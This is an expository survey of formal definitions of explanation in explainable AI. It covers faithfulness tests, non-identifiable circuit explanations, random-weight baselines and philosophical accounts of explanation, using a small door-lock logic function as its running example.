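# Formal Definitions of Explanation in Explainable AI

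## What a definition of explanation has to specify

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Researchers in the field use the word "explanation" for very different things, including a coloured overlay on a photograph, a short list of reasons for refusing a loan, and a diagram of components inside a language model. A formal definition of explanation is a mathematically precise rule for deciding which such objects explain a given fact about a model. Researchers have based these definitions on logic, axioms, causal models, description length and proof, and the resulting definitions conflict with one another.

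The disagreement matters in practice. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons, and some lenders now use machine-learning models to decide. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the stated reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. Checking this requires a standard for what "accurately reflect" means.

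### Neural networks and the questions people ask about them

A neural network is a function that maps numbers to numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness values of the pixels and outputs a score for each class it can assign. The network computes its outputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by coefficients called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total, such as "output 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0". The resulting value is the unit's activation, which changes with the network's input, while the weights stay the same. Developers design a training procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

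Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that a researcher can record every weight and activation in a network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than opacity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers know the arithmetic completely and still do not understand the system. An explanation of a network therefore selects or rearranges facts that anyone with the model file already has, and the hard part is to state which selections count as explanations.

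People ask different questions about a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces one line of research to the question of why a model made a particular decision. That question led to attributions, which are lists of numbers meant to give each input feature's share in the output. A later line of research, usually called mechanistic interpretability, started from the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. It tries to describe the internal steps the network takes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places it in the part of explainable AI that serves theorists rather than lay audiences.

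Even attribution methods differ in whether they explain one output or a behaviour of the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will survive. A global method gives age one importance score for the whole model, whereas a local method gives age a separate score for each patient.

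### How unsettled the term is

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, tried to measure how far the field is from an agreed answer. They had a language model read 617 papers on explainability from three large conferences and answer fixed yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. About 77% claimed a new method. About 11% claimed to contain a formal definition of what explaining entails. (The authors checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.)

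They also surveyed people who use the methods. Of 43 respondents, nine worked only with models simple enough to read directly. The other 34 named six classes of explanation and 40 distinct methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, with 24 mentions split across 16 methods. Of the 34, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15% had not checked but assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. A sample of 34, most of them academics, cannot reliably measure how common each method is, but it is enough to show that practitioners use the word "explanation" for very different objects.

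Some of the variety is surely legitimate, since a doctor and an engineer hunting for a bug want different things from an explanation. There is also a respectable case for leaving definitions until later, since deep learning prospered on methods that came before any theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because everyone could see predictions improving, while explainability has no such signal. That reply seems right, and it supports settling definitions early, because any score for explanations would first need a definition of what it measures.

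### A three-input example

Small cases bring out differences that large networks obscure. The running example here takes three inputs, each 0 or 1:

f(a,b,c) = a AND (b OR c)

As an example, suppose a door opens for a valid card together with a code, a fingerprint, or both. A truth table with eight rows describes its full behaviour. The most interesting input is (1,1,1), where all three are present and the door opens.

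| a | b | c | b OR c | f(a,b,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network of three units, with every weight equal to 1, computes this function. One hidden unit, h, adds b and c and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 0.5, so h = b OR c. The other hidden unit copies a. The output unit adds h to that copy and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both are 1, so the output is a AND h.

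The previous paragraph and the table completely describe the network and its behaviour, respectively, but it is unclear whether either explains why the output at (1,1,1) is 1. Someone might prefer the answer "because a and b are both 1", "mostly because of a", or "because h came out as 1 and so did the copy of a". Each answer has some merit, and they are different kinds of object.

### Target, candidate class, correctness test and cost

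To decide among such answers, a definition has to specify four things. The target is the fact about the model that needs explaining. The candidate class is the set of possible explanations. The correctness test is the rule that decides whether, or how well, a candidate is true of the model. The field usually calls passing this test "faithfulness", though *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, finds "truthfulness" and "fidelity" used for the same idea. The complexity measure is a quantity, such as size, bits or computing time, that ranks the candidates that pass.

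A heat map over an image is the explanation most people have seen, and it usually comes without any of the four things a definition has to specify. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky". The simplest heat map, a saliency map, colours each pixel by the gradient of the husky score, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A popular refinement, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, whose activations form a stack of coarse grids over the image. It averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and sets negative totals to zero. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out both recipes in a few lines, but a reader can follow either one exactly without knowing what question the heat map is meant to answer.

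If a definition does not state the target of an explanation, readers will assume their own. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2025) distinguishes the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. A map that highlights fur could therefore answer the second question well and the third badly.

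Confusing facts about the model with facts about the world is a worse mistake. Haufe and colleagues give a small example in which a model has to predict a quantity y, say the severity of a disease, from two measurements. The measurement x₂ is noise unrelated to y, and x₁ equals y − x₂. The best linear model adds the two and recovers y exactly, so x₂ has a weight of 1, the same as x₁, even though x₂ alone carries no information about the disease. Many popular attribution methods give x₂ a non-zero score, and a doctor who concludes from that score that x₂ is related to the disease will be wrong.

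The candidate class limits what an explanation can express. If h = b OR c and both inputs are 1, any scheme that treats b and c alike and divides the output of 1 between them must give each ½. The same is true for b AND c, so these numbers cannot show whether either input is enough or both are needed. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested saliency methods on data that follow AND and OR rules, and every method they analysed missed needed information in some scenarios.

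Some papers also don't specify what their numbers measure. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of heat maps for networks that process an image as a series of patches, found papers that describe the method's input only as a "feature map" or an "attention map". One such heat map shows which patches contribute to the score, while another shows how strongly the patches connect to the internal vector that the network uses for classification. The two can look much the same.

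Even an exact list of numbers needs a correctness test, and common tests conflict. Suppose attribution U gives a, b and c the scores 3, 2 and 0 at (1,1,1), while attribution V gives them 0, 1 and 1. Infidelity compares the scores with how the output changes when inputs change, and lower is better. If we set one input at a time to 0, the output falls by 1 for a and doesn't change for b or c. The squared errors are 4, 4 and 0 for U, an average of about 2.7, and 1, 1 and 1 for V, an average of 1, so V does better. Sufficiency keeps only the top-scoring inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. If we keep the top two, U does better, because U keeps a and b, which gives f(1,1,0) = 1, while V keeps b and c, which gives f(0,1,1) = 0.

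Shanklin and colleagues prove that the reversal is not limited to this function, since any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness (how far the output falls when the top-scoring inputs are deleted) can reverse each other's rankings. On their account, two tests can disagree without either being faulty, because the general demand for faithfulness leaves choices open, and those choices have to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

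If a paper states no test for its method's explanations, whatever the method produces counts as a success. Haufe and colleagues make this complaint about LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input. Its inventors never defined which features it should highlight. Readers are left to judge by whether the picture looks right, which is weak evidence. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that brain lesions often stand out in a scan, so an attribution method biased towards conspicuous shapes could mark the lesion whether or not the lesion was informative for the task.

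Small changes in a test can also change the explanation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that yields the same classification when all other pixels are masked. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) mentions a stricter variant, in which the chosen pixels must suffice whatever values the others take. For f(0,1,1) = 0, with masked inputs set to 0, the minimal set under the masking test is empty because f(0,0,0) is also 0. Under the stricter test, the explanation must include a = 0, since otherwise a could be 1 and the output would change.

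A definition needs a cost to rule out explanations that are correct but useless. For example, the whole image always suffices for its own classification, and the complete weight file is true of the model whatever the target. In the definitions above, "minimal" refers to a cost, the number of pixels. An ordinary heat map has no cost, so the size of its bright region depends on a threshold that somebody chose, perhaps because the result looked good. Moshkovitz and colleagues find the same problem in other methods, whose free parameters have no stated meaning.

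A definition's complexity measure and its correctness test can each rule out the same candidate. If the target is the whole table for f and the candidates are formulas, then (a AND b) OR (a AND c) matches all eight rows, just as a AND (b OR c) does. A definition that counts letters rejects the first formula because it is longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which compares outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also compares intermediate values. The longer formula would fail on explanatory faithfulness because the network computes b OR c and has no unit for a AND b.

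### Analysing the concept and formalising it

Choosing these four things well takes conceptual analysis, which means asking what a word ought to cover. Philosophers of science were doing this for "explanation" long before neural networks became important. Williams and colleagues do it for a related term, "feature", which interpretability researchers use sometimes for an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Which contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them are different research questions, and a formula that conflated them would not resolve the confusion.

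Formalisation then means stating the answer so that a machine could check it. For example, a program can confirm that "the values of a and b guarantee the output at (1,1,1)" by fixing a = 1 and b = 1, trying both values of c, and finding that the output is 1 each time.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. The model counts as explainable if the representation is accurate, the audience can understand the language, and the explanation meets its purpose. The four parts don't explicitly include audience or purpose, which may matter more than any of them in a hospital. But a program can test whether an audience understands something only after somebody chooses a measurable proxy for understanding, and that choice again requires conceptual work.

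A definition can also meet every formal standard and still fail to capture the concept of explanation. Under the masking test, a program can immediately verify that the empty set explains f(0,1,1) = 0, but most people would say that the door stayed shut because there was no valid card.

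## Why a model has unlimited explanations until the term is defined

Suppose somebody watches the door from the running example for a week in which no visitor presents both a code and a fingerprint. The observer has seen six of the eight rows of the table, all except (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). Each missing row could hold a 0 or a 1, so 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit the observations.

| Rule for opening the door | Output at (0,1,1) | Output at (1,1,1) |
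|---|---|---|
| a card, plus a code or a fingerprint or both | 0 | 1 |
| a card, plus exactly one of the other two | 0 | 0 |
| at least two of the three | 1 | 1 |
| exactly two of the three | 1 | 0 |

Some of these would be odd rules for a door, but they fit the observations. The number of rules that fit also grows very fast with the number of inputs. The truth table for a function of n binary inputs has 2ⁿ rows, and m observed rows leave 2^(2ⁿ − m) functions that fit. With ten inputs, someone who has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 rows still has 2²⁴ candidates, or nearly 17 million.

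Seeing the last two rows would determine the function, but not the explanation if the candidate explanations are formulas, because infinitely many formulas compute f. Some only add padding, such as "OR (a AND NOT a)", which can be repeated any number of times. Others describe different procedures. The formula (a AND b) OR (a AND c) checks the card twice, and "at least two of the three, AND a" counts credentials before it checks the card. More observations of the output can't separate these formulas, because they agree on every row.

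Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one value of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from the candidate class. The observer can't identify the function from six rows. Eight rows are enough to identify the function, but not the formula.

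### What looking inside the network adds

The wiring of a network rules out some candidate explanations that its outputs cannot, because networks with identical behaviour can differ inside. For the three-unit network, it rules out (a AND b) OR (a AND c). *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 are right every time. The researchers used interchange interventions, in which they replaced the activations of some hidden units with the values those units take on another input, and checked whether the output changed to match. They looked for the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

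Even if we know all the weights, though, more than one explanation can fit. Suppose an engineer gives the door network a spare unit, so that h₁ and h₂ both compute b OR c. The output unit now adds h₁, h₂ and twice the copy of a, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 2.5. The network's output is still the same for all eight inputs. It also stays the same if we delete either h₁ or h₂ by fixing it at 0, but if we delete both, the door never opens. So if an explanation is the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, this network has two, one containing h₁ and the other h₂, and we can't choose between them by learning more about the weights, because we already know them all.

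Researchers can also choose how to interpret an activation. In the original network, h adds b and c and gets 0, 1 or 2 before it applies its threshold. Someone who counts both 1 and 2 as "yes" will report b OR c, while someone who counts only 2 will report b AND c. Here the threshold of 0.5 makes b OR c the correct reading, because h passes on the same output for 1 and 2. But many networks pass graded values from unit to unit, and then the researcher has to choose which values count as "yes".

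### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met an extreme form of this problem long before interpretability research. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

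Putnam considers an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because outside radiation constantly disturbs it. He calls its state during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. He then maps s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B. Under this mapping the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, because Putnam chooses the mapping after the rock has gone through its states.

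Chalmers replies that the mapping must support counterfactuals. Under slightly different conditions, a rock in a state mapped to A would still have to move to a state mapped to B, and nothing in the construction ensures this. The automaton may also have states that never came up during those seven minutes, and the rock would have to make the right transitions for those too.

Chalmers shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the object contains a clock that reliably steps through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it (marks on a rock would do). Then, for any automaton without inputs, there is a mapping that satisfies all the counterfactuals. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but an object that also records every input it receives can implement any automaton whose outputs match its own. For example, a machine that always outputs 0, with a dial and a recorder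 attached, counts as implementing a machine that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0 regardless of the result.

Chalmers therefore also changes the candidate class, by requiring the automaton's states to have several components and mapping each component to a separate region of the physical system. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex automaton. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system goes through the states an automaton passes through on one particular run. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. The weaker claim matters little for explaining neural networks, because people want an explanation to hold for inputs that nobody has run yet.

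### Counting the explanations of very small networks

Researchers test explanations of neural networks by intervening on them as well as observing them, which might rule out more explanations than can be ruled out for a rock. Méloux and colleagues checked this on networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

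One study tested the two strategies that researchers use to find a mechanism. The first starts by locating a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is removed, and then works out what each neuron in it computes. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for every way to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted the activations, and found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

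The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. It tests the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. The researchers tried only two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but give different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of these explanations are incompatible by that standard, but it is rather generous. In a second XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four fitted. Two of the four were "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)" and "NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))". These put their steps in the same neurons and differ only in which activations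 they call 1 and which 0, so few people would call them rivals. But in each formula, the "A OR B" step, or its negation, could also be in either of two neurons, as with the door with a spare unit.

The labellings of one circuit in that second network also show that much of the surplus comes from input combinations that never occur. In one labelling, the two neurons in the first layer compute NAND ("not both inputs are 1") and NOR ("neither input is 1"). NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so a neuron in the next layer receives only three of the four combinations. On those three, "OR" and "copy the NAND neuron" give the same result, so both labels pass. The two missing rows caused the same problem for the observer at the door.

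As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one fit for an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

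These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models might behave differently, but the evidence so far suggests they don't. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits, or parts of the network, that could complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With the rest of the network switched off, each ranked the correct name above one wrong name in every example. That is much easier than reproducing GPT-2's actual probabilities, and a stricter test might well eliminate one or both circuits. Researchers in the field do use this test, though, and it did not single out one circuit.

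### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods standard at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a researcher analyses a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation.

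Several interpretability methods can appear to explain networks whose weights are random. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of networks and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. Heap and colleagues later found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights. Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model, can also succeed on random networks if the mapping between the two is unrestricted.

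*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds an experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, in which random weights replace the trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the internal vectors over each sentence, and split the averages into principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance level of p < 0.05. This parallels the dead salmon result, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations, and it also performed better than chance.

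Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but the probe needs a different fix. The researchers therefore used 1,000 sentences to compare the trained BERT with 100 copies that had fresh random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap widened towards the later layers. This is probably because random vectors still keep different words apart, so the probe itself can learn which words go with praise.

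For parts of speech, however, the middle layers of the trained BERT did beat the random copies. The researchers also probed another model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of places. The input word vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After random layers the figure fell to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. So this model had learned something about geography beyond its word vectors, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

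The general test is simple. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and computes

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048. What the test shows depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising every weight tests whether the architecture and the input are enough to produce the result. Randomising the later layers and keeping the word vectors tests what those layers add. The researcher can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network.

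*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls this a low bar. Beating random networks shows that training contributed something, but it can't show that one explanation of the trained network is better than its rivals. A network with random weights may also have something to explain. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and *The Dead Salmons* lists this result among its examples of fragility. But those networks did compute the gate, so they weren't dead salmons by the paper's own narrow definition, and the problem was that they had too many explanations.

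### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The paper separates four problems that people often lump together, and the door can illustrate each one. Estimation error means that the answer depends on which data the researcher collected, as when two observers see different rows. Misspecification means that even the best candidate fits badly. If the only candidates are single inputs, the best is "the door opens whenever there is a card", which is wrong when there is only a card. Non-identifiability means that incompatible candidates fit equally well, as h₁ and h₂ do. A mismatch between measurement and claim means that the researcher measured one thing and reported another. For example, a researcher could use the sum inside h to determine whether the code and the fingerprint were both present, then wrongly report that the network uses this fact.

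More data reduces estimation error, and randomised networks reveal many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two sources. In underspecification, many candidates predict the same data, and the remedy is to narrow the candidate class. The observer at the door could assume that an extra credential never locks anybody out, which would cut the four rules to two. In overdetermination, the system contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Narrowing the class helps less here because every candidate describes a real mechanism. The remedy is to query the system further, usually by intervening on it.

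### Explanations as surrogate models

To say exactly when an explanation is identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a surrogate model, a simpler thing that answers questions about the network in the network's place. A researcher has to state three things. The query distribution μ says which questions matter and how much, such as "what is the output on this input?" or "what would it be if this unit were 1?" The admissible set E contains the allowed surrogates. The discrepancy D measures how far a surrogate's answer is from the network's. The error of a surrogate e is then

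L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the task is identifiable if exactly one member of E has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The lowest error itself shows whether the admissible set was any good.

In this framework, μ covers the target, E is the candidate class, and μ and D together make up the correctness test. Cost has no separate place, so a preference for small circuits enters as a restriction on E or as a prior, a weighting that favours some candidates in advance. People can still choose μ, E and D so that a favourite explanation wins, but they must declare the choice, which lets readers see that the explanation faced few serious alternatives.

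The choice of questions can reverse a finding. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. The model depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular city. Someone who asked only what happens when the neurons are set to zero could easily have concluded that they had found a "capital city circuit".

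A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what μ can do about overdetermination. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is A OR B. The admissible surrogates are the circuits ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, with any node outside the circuit set to 0. If μ contains only questions about the output for a given X, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. Asking for the smallest circuit removes {A, B} but leaves the other two. Swapping A and B leaves the network exactly as it was and turns one of these explanations into the other, so no preference that treats A and B alike can ever choose between them. (Simplicity is such a preference, and it has further problems as a tie-breaker.)

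The task becomes identifiable once we add questions about interventions. If we force A to be 1, the network outputs 1 even when X is 0. The circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it predicts 0 and fails. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when we force B to be 1, which leaves only {A, B}.

The paper proves more generally that, as long as some candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. However, the candidates that remain may be too complicated to help anyone understand the model. In this example, the only one left is the whole network. If μ contained every possible intervention on every unit of a large model, the only perfect surrogate might be as complicated as the model itself. When a researcher can't or won't ask enough questions to leave one candidate, the paper recommends reporting all the remaining candidates, in this case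 "A is enough, and so is B".

### When several explanations can coexist

Some philosophers would not consider any of this a fault. Williams and colleagues object to the hope of carving networks "at their joints" because it assumes without argument that a network has one natural decomposition. Biologists describe mechanisms at several levels, and no level is more truly the mechanism than the others. On this view, known as explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene in a particular context.

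Pluralism is surely right about explanations with different aims. A visitor needs the rule for opening the door and an electrician needs the wiring diagram, and the two are compatible. Pluralism is less helpful with the counts of Méloux and colleagues, who fixed the aim and the way of simplifying before counting. They point out that even then scientists sometimes accept more than one account. For example, Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

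The example from mechanics suggests that having several explanations is harmful if they disagree on any question someone will use them to answer, and harmless otherwise. The formulas a AND (b OR c) and (a AND b) OR (a AND c) are interchangeable for a guard who only wants to know who can get in. The four rules that fit six rows disagree on that question, because only two of them would admit a burglar with a stolen code and a copied fingerprint but no card.

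In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a case where having many explanations seems harmless. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found with only one kind of word also helped with other words, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Reporting separate mechanisms for rare and common words would have been wrong, but someone who used one of these circuits to predict the model's copying would have lost little by choosing it over another.

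*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a case in which having many explanations is harmful. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a company might want to cite a circuit. Mahale searched GPT-2 for circuits using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement for the documentation. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, and with size left out of the statement, the layers differed in 27% of pairs. The study covers only one task and one old model, but pluralism doesn't solve the problem of two auditors contradicting each other about where a decision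 is made. The results may differ so much from those of Makou and colleagues because they varied the words and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale varied the method, including the correctness test.

Multiple explanations also matter to anyone who wants to change a model, because disabling one circuit may leave another that produces the same behavior. In a second experiment, Yavuz found groups of 12 neurons in three small language models that could switch the answer to a two-step riddle, then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 riddles where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer alone. In the example of the door with a spare unit, if an engineer finds only the circuit through h₁ and disables h₁ to keep the door shut, the door still opens exactly as before. If she knows about both circuits, she can disable the copy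 of a, which they share.

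## Testing a proposed definition against cases

The standard way to analyze a concept in philosophy is to propose conditions and test them against counterexamples. For explanation, the conditions should be met by all explanations and nothing else. Critics look for non-explanations that meet the conditions, which would show that the conditions are too weak, or explanations that don't, which would show that they are too strong. The proposer then revises the conditions, and critics search again.

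We might first define an explanation of an output as any set of true statements from which the output follows. A network's weights and input together meet this definition, because anyone with enough time can calculate the output from them. But people who already have the weights still ask why the network does what it does. An obvious fix is to also require an explanation to be much shorter than the network.

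Suppose a network decides whether to open a door from three binary inputs: card, code and fingerprint. A definition that requires an explanation only to be short and true would accept "the door opens at (1,1,1) because it opens at (1,1,1)", which explains nothing. If we also require the explanation to cover other inputs, a lookup table of all eight input combinations qualifies. The table would be far too long with a hundred inputs, but with three it is no longer than a description of the wiring. It gives no reason for any output, so we might also require the steps from input to output. "The door checks the card with the code, then the card with the fingerprint, and opens if either check succeeds" lists steps and gives the correct output for every input, but the network has no unit that performs either check. The definition must therefore require the steps to be ones the network itself performs.

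The conditions are now too strong. If a visitor with only a card asks why the door stayed shut, "you need a code or a fingerprint as well" is a good explanation, but it has no steps. Some networks have also memorised some of their answers, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept, and a lookup table may be the right account of how a network produces those answers. One solution is to restrict the definition to a particular kind of question, such as how a network computes its outputs.

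Plausible but false accounts of a model are a problem in real research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published analyses of networks that learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group (for instance, combining two reorderings of a list). Both looked like valid explanations of the same model, but they proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms.

### Accounts from the philosophy of science

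In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. A law has to be true of all cases, and not by accident. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of this school board are bald" isn't, even if it is true.

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction explains the shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The door example has the same problem. We can deduce that a = 1 from the network's rule and the fact that the door opened, but the door's opening doesn't explain why the visitor was carrying a card.

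AI researchers have kept the idea that an explanation can be a proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the step-by-step calculation of a network's output is itself a formal proof that the network gives that output. In *What Is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that Hempel's model and other familiar accounts apply to neural networks as they would to anything else, however complicated the network. They define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one. On this view, the copy of the weights is an explanation that nobody has interpreted yet. The definition leaves open which of the many possible interpretations are good.

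James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines explanation in terms of interventions. Roughly, an explanation states a relationship between two quantities that still holds when someone changes one of them, and so shows how the other would respond. By this definition, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, because sawing off half the pole shortens the shadow, while removing the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged.

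Some good explanations seem to involve no intervention, though. For example, a short proof fully explains why a single threshold unit never learns XOR, however long its developers train it. The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold t. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Then w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires a 0. Nobody can intervene on a theorem, but Woodward allowed that such cases might be non-causal explanations, which answer a question about how things could have been different without describing an intervention.

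*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies Woodward's manipulationist account of explanation to AI. It defines an explanation as a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. An explanation is deeper if its variables are more abstract, if it covers more cases, or if it is more accurate. For the door, "with a valid code, the output equals a" covers four rows. "The output is a AND s, where s means that there is a second credential" is deeper, because it covers all eight rows and has a more abstract variable. "Without the card, the door would have stayed shut" describes only one case, so it isn't a generalisation. The copy of the weights meets the definition because it predicts the output for every input, but it is shallow because its variables are as concrete as they could be. Calling it a shallow explanation seems fairer than denying that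 it is an explanation. The definition doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a more abstract variable.

Mechanist philosophers such as Carl Craver think that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts are organised. Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is that changing the part changes the phenomenon and triggering the phenomenon changes the part. The door with a spare unit is a counterexample, because deleting h₁ alone has no effect even though h₁ is surely part of how the door works. A natural repair is to test combinations of parts.

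Circuits researchers have adopted most of the mechanists' vocabulary, but Williams and colleagues think these researchers have neglected another lesson from the mechanists, which is to study behaviour alongside internal parts. Careful tests of where a model fails, or what it does in unusual cases, can expose the "signature" of one algorithm and rule out others before anyone examines the network's internals.

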